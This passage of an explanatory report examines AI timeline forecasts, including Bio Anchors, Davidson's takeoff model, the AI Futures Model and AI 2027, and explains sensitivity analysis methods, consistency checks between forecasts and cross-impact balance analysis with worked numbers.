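The error came from both the source and the adjustment. The image study's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to 1.7x a year, so on a logarithmic scale Cotra's cautious adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the gap between 1.3x and 3x. The rest came from the study itself. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a model from 2012 had become easy.

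The influential forecast put transformative AI at around 2050. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* called it the most informative forecast its author knew of, but warned that the method needed many uncertain assumptions.

### What the error cost

Alexander compares the growth in effective compute that Bio Anchors and a later model expected, about 3.6x a year, with an estimate of 10.7x based on Epoch AI's data. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and he puts the distance to artificial general intelligence at about twelve orders of magnitude. The time to cover it is the distance divided by the growth rate:

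12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

That is the difference between 2042 and 2032. Dividing the expected 3.6x by the 1.3x for algorithms separates the two errors and leaves about 2.8x for physical compute.

| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 17.9 |
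| Algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 11.7 |

Correcting only algorithmic progress removes most of the delay, as Alexander says. If Cotra had used the image study's 1.7x without slowing it down, the answer would still have been about 18 years.

Some of her other errors canceled out. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, so keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. But this offsetting protects only the middle of the forecast. By his account, the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, and the offsetting anchors did not correct a growth rate that every anchor shared.

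### Davidson's model repeats the error

In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate model in which AI speeds up AI research and attracts more investment as it improves. According to Alexander's figures, it moved the median from 2053 to 2043. A reader could have taken the two forecasts as rough confirmation that the technology was decades away.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson and the economic model GATE both determined the compute needed for artificial general intelligence by the same method as Cotra's Bio Anchors, so neither is independent of Cotra's work.

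Davidson's growth rates were also low. In the original settings, world output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of computing used for training grows about 55%. Together, these make physical compute for training grow about 1.9x a year, before counting a slow improvement in hardware. Research inputs for algorithms grow 18% a year, plus a little for population, and each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of performance. Algorithms therefore improve about 1.2x a year, close to Cotra's figure.

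John Crox re-estimated Davidson's model in a 2025 report, *Takeoff speeds update*. He replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's figures of 4–5x a year for physical compute and about 3x for algorithms. His totals for the growth of effective compute, which differ from Alexander's, are about 12x a year in the update and 2.5x in the original model. He calls this scaling "5 times faster", which compares the yearly multiples. The dates depend on the logarithm of effective compute, which grows 2.7 times as fast.

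At constant rates, twelve orders of magnitude would take 11 years at 12x a year and 30 years at 2.5x, so the gap between expectation and reality is almost twice as long as it is under Alexander's figures. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap in Davidson's growth rate, compared with about three-quarters under Alexander's figures.

These divisions are only a guide to what the full model does, because its growth rates change over time. Crox ran it with each of his changes separately and then with both:

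| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox cut the compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, based on a judgement of how much AI could already do. He estimated that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, but admitted that this was hard to ground in data. He then measured from those systems, using Davidson's estimate that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. His scenarios for full automation range from 2026 to the mid-2030s, with a summary date of around 2030.

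### Disagreement over what went wrong

In Crox's report, the new growth rates alone bring the date in Davidson's model to late 2034. Getting to 2030 or earlier also takes the lower requirement, which Crox calls the more debatable change. The report therefore doesn't support Alexander's claim that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. The mistake in algorithmic progress was large, but it wasn't the only reason Davidson's date was late.

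Crox's two changes also share an input, the rate of algorithmic progress. To express the 2024 systems in terms of 2022 algorithms, he multiplied their physical compute by 3 for each year of progress, then calculated the new requirement from the result. When he tested the lower requirement alone, it was based on progress of 3x a year, while the rest of the model still used about 1.2x. At 1.2x, the requirement would have been roughly ten times lower, and the model would presumably have given a date before 2032. In the version with both changes, an error in the 3x figure moves the starting point and the requirement by the same amount. The gap between them stays the same, but the error still affects how fast the model closes it.

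Other critics think the Bio Anchors model itself was flawed, not just one of its numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued at the time that the biological comparisons were irrelevant and that some new approach would make the calculation obsolete. Some of his defenders say this has happened, because recent models improved greatly by reasoning at length before they answer, while training compute grew much less than it did for earlier generations. Alexander accepts that progress in time horizons sped up around 2024, but thinks the change is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

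Part of this dispute is about how to classify reasoning. Cotra's model had the right structure but too low a rate if reasoning counts as algorithmic progress, and the wrong structure if it counts as a new approach. A harder objection to answer is that the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on settings that all seemed reasonable in 2020, so people could choose the settings that matched what they already believed.

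The corrected 3x is also very uncertain. The wide interval in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study corresponds to halving times of 2 to 22 months. With physical compute growing 3.6x a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take 5 to 17 years. The 22-month halving time is only two months shorter than the shortest one Cotra used.

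## Finding the assumptions that drive the results

The Bio Anchors spreadsheet could give a date of 2030 or 2050 because a few of its settings affect the date far more than the others. In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst looks for such settings by changing a model's inputs and recording how much the output changes. Quick versions of this analysis can miss the input that matters most.

### One input at a time

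Suppose AI systems complete one-hour coding tasks 80% of the time, and companies can automate all their coding once that 80% time horizon reaches some much greater length. The first doubling of the horizon takes four months, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before it. If d is 1, growth is exponential. If d is 0.9, every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and growth is superexponential, meaning faster than exponential. The time needed for n doublings is

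months = 4 × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

or simply 4n if d is 1. The table gives the results for two possible requirements, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours. (A task of 125 years sounds absurd, but Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures authors, has used that figure as his median.)

| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Months if d = 1 | Months if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.0 | 44 | 27 |
| 125 years | 17.9 | 72 | 34 |

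The simplest analysis changes one input and leaves the others alone. If d is held at 0.9, raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 adds only 7 months, but if d is held at 1, the same change adds 28 months. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. One-at-a-time analysis can't detect interactions because it never changes two inputs together.

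### Dividing up the variance

A better analysis varies all the inputs at once, usually by Monte Carlo sampling, and divides the variance of the output among them. The shares are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of Xᵢ while everything else still varies. If that average changes a lot as Xᵢ changes, the input matters by itself. The total index also counts every interaction that involves the input:

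Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all other inputs)] ÷ Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of every other input.

If the four results in the table are equally likely, the first-order index is 64% for d and 26% for the requirement. Their interaction accounts for the other 10%, so the total indices are 74% and 36%. An analyst with time to research only one of them should choose d.

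### When inputs move together

Sobol indices are easy to interpret only if the inputs are independent. Take a model that just adds two inputs, Y = X₁ + X₂, each with a variance of 1. If they are independent, the variance of Y is 1 + 1 = 2. If they have a correlation of 0.8, it is

1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

An analysis that assumes independence calculates a variance of 2 instead of 3.6, which makes the typical error look a quarter smaller than it is. It still correctly attributes half of the variance to each input, so the results give no sign of the missing variance. Changing one input at a time doesn't reveal the problem either, because raising X₁ by 1 raises Y by 1 whatever the correlation.

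Calculating Sobol indices from the correlated inputs creates a different problem. When X₁ is known, the best guess for X₂ is 0.8 × X₁, so the average output is 1.8 × X₁, with a variance of 3.24. The first-order index of each input is therefore 3.24 ÷ 3.6 = 90%, which suggests that each explains nearly all the variance in the output, and the two indices add up to 180%. The total index of each input is only 10%, which suggests that neither matters much, because knowing one input leaves little uncertainty about the other.

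Shapley effects resolve this with a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the additional variance it explains, averaged over all the orders. In the example, whichever input comes first explains 3.24 and the other explains the remaining 0.36. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each is credited with 1.8, or 50% of the variance. Shapley effects always add up to 100%, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

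Shapley effects are slow to calculate because ten inputs have 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice analysts sample some of them. Someone also has to estimate the correlations between the inputs first. An input can have a large Shapley effect even if the output doesn't depend on it. X₂ would still get 32% of the credit if the model used only X₁, because the two are correlated.

### Changing the form of the model

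All these methods keep the model's equations fixed. In 2025 the computational physicist who blogs as titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's time horizons. The curves fitted the data almost equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. An analyst who only varied the numbers in one curve could easily have missed the other possibility.

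titotal also drew six curves, each of which someone could defend with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data. They put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. (The two steepest reached at least one forecaster's threshold in mid-2026, which has passed without a superhuman coder.) There is no variance formula for this kind of uncertainty because nobody can list all the possible equations. The best an analyst can do is run several forms on the same inputs and report every result.

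### Changing a shared assumption everywhere

Linked forecasts also need a test in which the analyst simultaneously changes a shared assumption in every forecast that uses it and records which conclusions change. As with a common draw, all the forecasts then describe the same world.

Suppose compute for the largest training runs grows 5x a year, the 80% time horizon doubles every four months, and each doubling raises the harm from misuse by 10%. If the growth rate of compute halves, then under Whitfill and colleagues' rule the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

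| Conclusion | Original | Compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the largest training run is 1,000 times larger | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Time until the horizon grows from one hour to one year | 3.7 years | 7.3 years |
| Harm after four years, compared with today | 3.1x | 1.8x |
| Reduction in harm from a safeguard that stops 60% of attacks | 60% | 60% |

The first three conclusions all change when the assumption about compute growth changes, so none of them is evidence that the others rest on the right assumption. The conclusion about the safeguard stays the same, so a policymaker who doubts the compute forecast can still use that conclusion. It could still change under a different assumption about something else, such as how quickly attackers adapt. The analyst should repeat the test for every input that several forecasts use.

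### How the AI Futures Model gets its dates

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 suits these methods well because one of its 33 parameters can outweigh most of the others. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The model first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It plots METR's time horizons by release date against its estimates of the effective compute available on each date. It then extends the resulting curve to the time horizon the forecaster thinks an automated coder requires.

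The second part of the model estimates when a company will have that much effective compute. The forecasters supply projections of the company's computing power and staff. As effective compute grows, AI systems automate a larger share of coding, along an S-curve that reaches 100% at the automated coder. Faster coding allows more experiments, which also need compute, and the experiments lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute further, and the cycle repeats until effective compute reaches the required level.

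Time horizons therefore affect the date mainly by setting the target. Compute affects how fast the company approaches it, through larger training runs and more experiments.

The results depend heavily on d, or a parameter very close to it. In the full model, this parameter sets how much effective compute must grow for each doubling of the horizon, relative to the previous doubling. In his note for METR, Kwa reports that changing it can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

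The effect is so large because when d is below 1, each doubling takes less growth than the one before, so the total growth needed is limited however many doublings remain. At 0.9, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as much growth as the first. At 1, the total has no limit, and the later doublings fall in the 2030s and 2040s, when the forecasters expect compute to grow more slowly.

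The 2049 date appears to come from Lifland's settings, which include the 125-year requirement. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, whose requirement was three years at the time, replied that exponential growth gave 2035 with his own settings. So part of the 21-year range comes from d's interaction with the other parameters, including the requirement.

Data alone can't yet settle the value of d. Kokotajlo's main argument for a value below 1 is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the matter and would rather estimate directly how much AI helps researchers.

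Kwa also argued that such estimates are already evidence against the latest dates. If AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, at that pace it would reach 95% by the time the horizon reached 14 years, far short of 125 years. An AI Futures author replied that there was too little evidence on current uplift to support such a calculation. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't set d, the requirement and current uplift separately, because evidence about one of them limits what the other two can be.

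The AI Futures model includes some correlations, for example between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at choosing experiments. As a result, AI that has taken over research accelerates itself at least as sharply as in the previous model in 35% of simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. Both figures count only the acceleration from AI's improving choice of experiments. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link between early arrival and fast progress is right. He suspects that a superhuman coder arriving late could also lead to very fast progress, because companies would have built up so much computing power by then.

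### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required horizon from three years to one. A rough calculation with the formula at the start of this section suggests that the shorter doubling time mattered more. With d at 0.9, it alone brings the date forward by 11 months, and the lower requirement alone by less than 3. If d were 1, the figures would be 19 months and 9.

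In August the AI Futures Project said that forecasting with time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over d. All three authors now give the most weight to the newer method based on coding uplift, the speed-up that programmers get from AI. The update also includes a simple version of that method with only three parameters. It assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1x grows exponentially:

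months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. These give 21 months, or May 2028. Each of the other rows in the table replaces one of these inputs with another figure mentioned in the update.

| Changed input | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
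| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends less on the required uplift, which is a guess about a future technology, than on the current uplift, which researchers could measure today. This is an advantage over the time-horizon method, where the forecast can depend heavily on guesses about the far end of the curve.

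But the table understates how much depends on Anthropic's staff surveys. The 4x and 3.5-month figures both come from them, so this is another correlated case. Someone who trusts the surveys should change both inputs, which moves the date to May 2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's medians give. If they think the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, they have reason to doubt both figures.

The August edition was still the latest timelines update on the AI Futures Project's list of posts in early October 2026.

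### Testing the simpler model

Kwa wrote his eight-parameter model partly because he found the larger one hard to understand. His note for METR reduces it to two equations:

f = σ(v × (log CS − log E))

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

In the first equation, f is the share of AI research that AI can do, C is compute and S is the efficiency of the algorithms, so CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research, and v sets how quickly f rises. The second equation describes how the research staff, L, improve S. They work only on the tasks AI can't do, so they have more time for each as f rises. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

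Kwa draws most of his inputs independently, from distributions that peak at a central value and fall in a straight line to zero on either side. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032. (Further down, the note says mid-2032, and Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date.)

In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa holds one parameter at a series of values, samples the others and plots the median date. This is close to what a first-order Sobol index measures, although he doesn't calculate shares of variance. Only β and v make much difference. A β of 0.9, near the top of his range, delays the date to 2034, and he thinks that getting past 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation.

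Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". This fits poorly with his other finding, that one parameter can move the model's date by 21 years, because a plain exponential is itself a simplification. He showed only that a forecaster can remove time horizons altogether and still get a date in the early 2030s.

The shared-assumption test helps separate what the two models share from what they don't. Raising d to 1 shifts the AI Futures Model's forecast by years but leaves Kwa's unchanged, because his model has no d. His model therefore provides separate evidence on that question, and it gives some reason to doubt the 2049 date, provided his guesses about automation are right.

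If compute grows more slowly, however, both dates move later. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, effective compute has to grow about two-millionfold from January 2026 to reach 99% automation. At the initial rate of 13x a year, that takes 5.7 years, a little less than in the full model, where growth later slows. If the growth rate of physical compute halves, it takes 7.0 years if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, or 11.3 years if their growth rate halves too. Kwa's equations give a figure between 7.0 and 11.3 years. Kwa borrowed from the larger model on compute, so the agreement between the two models is not evidence that their compute assumptions are right.

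Kwa's other changes partly offset one another. He assumed that AI never automates research completely and that work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another, which both delay the date. He also let compute and labour substitute for each other more easily, which brings it forward. Two models that differ in several ways can agree because the differences cancel. A fairer test of robustness would start with the AI Futures Model, keep the inputs the same, make one of Kwa's changes at a time, and record the date after each.

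The agreement has also weakened since February. The AI Futures medians have moved to 2028 and 2030, while Kwa's published figure is still 2032. The milestones were never quite the same either, since his covers all of AI research and theirs covers only coding.

### The dispute over AI 2027

An earlier AI Futures forecast had already led to an argument about sensitivity. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting model forecast when superhuman coders would arrive. One of its two methods started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and assigned a 40–45% probability to superexponential growth with d at 0.9.

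titotal noticed that this curve becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon and whatever the requirement. A Reddit user had already run the authors' code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. That is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The next table shows why, using Lifland's requirement at the time, 10 years, and leaving out any help from AI with the research.

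| Starting time horizon | Months if d = 1 | Months if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

Lifland at first disputed the claim that the model ignored the present time horizon. He argued that the median in these tests had moved from 2027 to 2035, which is a very different result. He was right about the median, which also reflects the simulations without superexponential growth. But eight years is a tiny shift for such a large change in the starting horizon, and he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

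He explained that the authors had effectively based the superexponential settings on the time horizon current at the time. If AI had been able to do only much shorter tasks, they would have thought strong superexponential growth less likely. They believed the two inputs were linked, but the model treated them as separate. This hardly matters for small errors in the starting horizon. The extreme test was useful because it revealed a missing link that ordinary tests wouldn't have.

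titotal also objected that even the "exponential" simulations weren't exponential, because AI sped up research in all of them. Another critic argued that the authors were counting evidence twice. METR's trend had recently become steeper, and they cited this in support of superexponential growth, although AI's help with research could explain it instead. Lifland answered that the two were different processes and that a model should include both. That is reasonable, but one change in the trend can't fully support two separate explanations.

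Lifland and Kokotajlo replied jointly, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and withdrew one argument for superexponential growth. They admitted that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model well. They defended using estimates where data were missing and said theirs was still the best model available. They first wrote that the criticism wouldn't move their median significantly, then added that it plausibly would. A version from around the same time allowed d to vary and gave medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method.

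### What sensitivity analysis misses

An input with only one possible value contributes nothing to the variance, so its Sobol index is zero however much the results depend on it. The original AI 2027 model fixed d and the starting horizon, so an automatic ranking of its inputs would have put d last, tied with every other fixed input. The compute path in Kwa's model has the same problem. An analyst should look for fixed values like these before reading any ranking.

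A range can also be too narrow to reveal a problem. AI 2027's second method used RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering in machine learning. The authors fitted an S-curve to AI systems' scores and asked when it would reach 1.5, their estimate for the best human. They had to guess the ceiling of the curve and chose 2.0. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast barely changed. titotal pointed out that all of these were above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never get there. The authors had reasons to expect higher scores, but their test couldn't have shown how much depended on that expectation. (It didn't matter much in the end, because the final simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by judgement.)

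Kwa's ranges may be too narrow as well. An AI Futures author told him that his model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own view was less certain. He wanted to test the model on past data, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it on.

No analysis can vary an input that isn't in the model. AI 2027 assumed that software doesn't become harder to improve as it gets better, and its authors noticed this only when they built their next model. That model left out the time it takes to retrain a system with new algorithms. When the AI Futures Project added it in August 2026, they found that very fast progress became less likely. In the same update, they state that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns.

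Forecasters can allow for missing inputs only by judgement. Using the model, Brendan Halstead, the August update's third author, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He then lowered it to 60%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns".

An assumption is hardest to find when every model in the comparison shares it. Kwa and the AI Futures Project both treat effective compute as a single number that determines what AI can do, and both use the same basic equation for how algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project itself calls the idea that one compute figure determines capability "increasingly fraught". Its model has separate curves for coding and for choosing experiments, but both rise with the same effective compute, as does revenue in its newest method.

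## Checking that forecasts and scenarios fit together

Sensitivity analysis applies within a single model, but most readers have a collection of forecasts by different people and need to know whether all the forecasts could be true at once. Simple arithmetic rules out some combinations without any need to debate the evidence.

### Probability checks

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 probability that compute growth slows by 2030. The forecaster also thinks a certain capability will arrive by then with probability 0.2 if compute slows and 0.7 if it doesn't. The overall probability of the capability must then be

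0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45

If the forecaster has published a 0.6 chance of the capability, at least one of the four numbers has to change. The arithmetic doesn't show which one, but it does show how much each would have to change. To keep the 0.6, the forecaster could cut the chance of a slowdown to 0.2, or raise the chance of the capability despite a slowdown from 0.2 to 0.5. The only other option is to make the capability certain if compute doesn't slow, which few people would defend.

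This check applies to one person's answers. A group's medians can fail it even when every member passes, as in this example:

| | Compute slows | Capability if it slows | Capability if it doesn't | Capability overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Forecaster B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Forecaster C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

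The medians are the four conflicting numbers above, even though each person's own answers are consistent. An auditor who has only the medians should therefore ask for the individual answers before calling the forecasts inconsistent.

Forecasts of how quantities are related can also conflict. Suppose compute growth, capability growth and misuse can each be high or low. One forecaster gives an 80% chance that compute and capability will match (both high or both low), and another gives an 80% chance that capability and misuse will match. Compute and misuse can differ only if at least one of those pairs doesn't match. Each pair has a 20% chance of not matching, so the chance that compute and misuse differ is at most 40%. But a third forecaster gives misuse a 50% chance of being high whatever happens to compute, which implies a 50% chance that they differ. The three forecasts are therefore inconsistent,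 even though any two of them are compatible.

An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070. If automating AI research requires automating coding, then AI research can't be more likely than coding to be automated by any given date. Median forecasts follow these rules too if the same people answered both questions and each person's answers were consistent.

### Power, chips and money

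A compute forecast commits its author to amounts of electricity, hardware and money, even if the author never mentions them. The power a training run needs is

power in watts = training FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per joule × duration in seconds)

A 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP needs nearly 12 million chips and nearly 12 gigawatts of power if each chip performs 10^15 useful FLOP a second and draws 1,000 watts including cooling. At $20,000 each, the chips cost about $230 billion, but if the developer uses them for four years, this run's share is only about $16 billion. A forecaster who compares "spending" with a company's budget needs to know whether it means the full price of the chips or the run's share.

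If another forecast limits the largest training run of that year to 6 gigawatts, the two forecasts conflict unless the run lasts 200 days or chips become twice as efficient. In those cases, the auditor should check that the capability forecast accounts for the longer wait or the better chips.

Two growth rates can also be incompatible if they continue for long enough. According to Epoch AI, compute for frontier training runs has grown 5x a year, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold has grown 2.5x a year. If both trends continued and runs stayed the same length, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest run would double each year. If that share started at 2%, it would reach 100% in under six years.

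Cost limits compute growth at about the same time. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) report in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that the cost of the compute for training frontier models rose 2.8x a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, the cost would grow from about $60 million in 2023 to $300 billion, roughly 1% of US output, in 2031. Cotra assumed that developers would spend at most 1% of national output. A forecaster who accepts that ceiling has to assume that spending growth slows by the early 2030s, and that compute growth slows with it unless prices fall much faster. Power may become a constraint slightly earlier, since Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that it begins to limit the growth of training runs around 2030.

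### Cross-impact balance analysis

Forecasters can't use arithmetic to tell whether slow capability growth is consistent with high misuse, because the answer depends on how one affects the other. In 2006 the physicist Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published cross-impact balance analysis, a method for such questions that uses rough scores from experts instead of probabilities.

The analyst first chooses the factors and the states each can be in. Here the factors are compute growth (fast or slow), capability growth (fast or slow) and misuse (high or low). Experts then score, usually from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor pushes the others towards or away from each of their states. They count only direct effects, so if compute growth raises misuse only by making systems more capable, its scores for misuse are 0.

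I made up the scores below for illustration, assuming that capability growth attracts investment in compute and that serious misuse leads governments to restrict some large training runs.

| State | Push towards fast compute growth | Push towards fast capability growth | Push towards high misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast compute growth | | +2 | 0 |
| Slow compute growth | | −2 | 0 |
| Fast capability growth | +2 | | +2 |
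| Slow capability growth | −2 | | −2 |
| High misuse | −1 | 0 | |
| Low misuse | 0 | 0 | |

For each combination of states, the analyst adds up the scores that act on each factor. A positive total pushes the factor towards fast or high, a negative total pushes it towards slow or low, and a total of zero has no effect. The analyst keeps a combination only if no total pushes a factor out of its state.

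| Compute | Capability | Misuse | Total for compute | Total for capability | Total for misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | high | +1 | +2 | +2 | kept |
| fast | fast | low | +2 | +2 | +2 | misuse rises |
| fast | slow | high | −3 | +2 | −2 | all three change |
| fast | slow | low | −2 | +2 | −2 | compute and capability change |
| slow | fast | high | +1 | −2 | +2 | compute and capability change |
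| slow | fast | low | +2 | −2 | +2 | all three change |
| slow | slow | high | −3 | −2 | −2 | misuse falls |
| slow | slow | low | −2 | −2 | −2 | kept |

Two of the eight combinations are consistent. Slow compute growth with fast capability growth fails on both factors, so anyone who forecasts it has to explain what holds compute back even though capable systems attract investment, and what keeps capability growing fast despite the slow growth in compute. The version with high misuse becomes consistent if the analyst adds both a power shortage that scores −3 for compute and independent algorithmic progress that scores +3 for capability, but not if they add only one.

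Changing a single score can also change the outcome. If the experts expect misuse to provoke strict limits on training, they might change the score for its effect on compute from −1 to −3. The total for compute in the top row then falls to −1, leaving only the slow future.

Real studies have more factors and need software. Ten factors with three states each make 59,049 combinations and require 810 scores, which the experts must then explain to anyone who wants to check them.

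### Tournament forecasts in two timeline models

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of their answers correspond roughly to inputs of AI timeline models, so one can compare the dates those inputs imply with the dates the participants forecast directly.

In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar entered forecasts from the XPT forecasting tournament into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The model starts from the amount of text a judge would have to read to be 90% sure that an AI, and not a scientist, had written it. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that if this amount is longer than a typical scientific paper, the model treats the AI as able to automate science. The model estimates the compute needed to train such an AI from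 scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text. The tournament had no question about this compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Epoch AI's figure and used the tournament's forecasts for the growth rates and current spending.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6x–4.5x | 1.2x–1.6x | 1.4x–1.7x |
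| Cost of the largest training run | $60m (2023) | $35m (2024) | $60m (2024) |
| Growth in that cost per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

(The ranges are 80% intervals for Epoch AI and 90% intervals for the forecasters. Elsewhere in the post, Hadshar gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as the equivalent of 2.2x–5.6x.)

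Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, did the same with Cotra's Bio Anchors model.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1bn (2025) | $35m (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
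| Probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Implied median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The superforecasters' intervals put the implied date anywhere from about 2065 to after 2100.

In both comparisons, spending growth caused more of the difference than any other input. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, the cost of the largest training run rises from $35 million in 2024 to only $300 million in 2050. The forecasts of algorithmic progress are more conservative than Epoch AI's and more aggressive than Cotra's, although both comparisons use the same answers to a question about image classification.

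Even with these slow growth rates, both models give far earlier dates than the forecasters did. For transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters' own 3.75% compares with 53% from the Direct Approach and about 35% from Cotra's model. (They did give a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, but for both answers to make sense, that must be a much lower bar.)

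One possible explanation is that the forecasts are inconsistent, and some of them are. The survey at the end of the tournament defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output exceed its previous peak by more than 15% within a year. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but only a 3% chance of growth of that size by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. Unless different people answered the two questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves. During the tournament, the experts who later completed the survey had put the probability of such growth by 2100 at 16.9%, which would have been consistent with their 16% for transformative AI by 2070.

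However, these contradictions are only a few percentage points wide, and the gap between the Direct Approach and the forecasters' own answers is about 49 points for both groups. The other explanation is that the forecasters don't believe the model. The opening check of this section gives a rough measure of how strongly they would have to disbelieve it. If the model is right, the superforecasters' inputs imply a 53% chance by 2070. Even if they thought that transformative AI was impossible by then whenever the model is wrong, an overall 3.75% leaves at most

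3.75 ÷ 53 = 7%

for the chance that the model is right. The limit is 25% for the experts, and 11% for the superforecasters and Cotra's model. Since these are medians, the limits are approximate.

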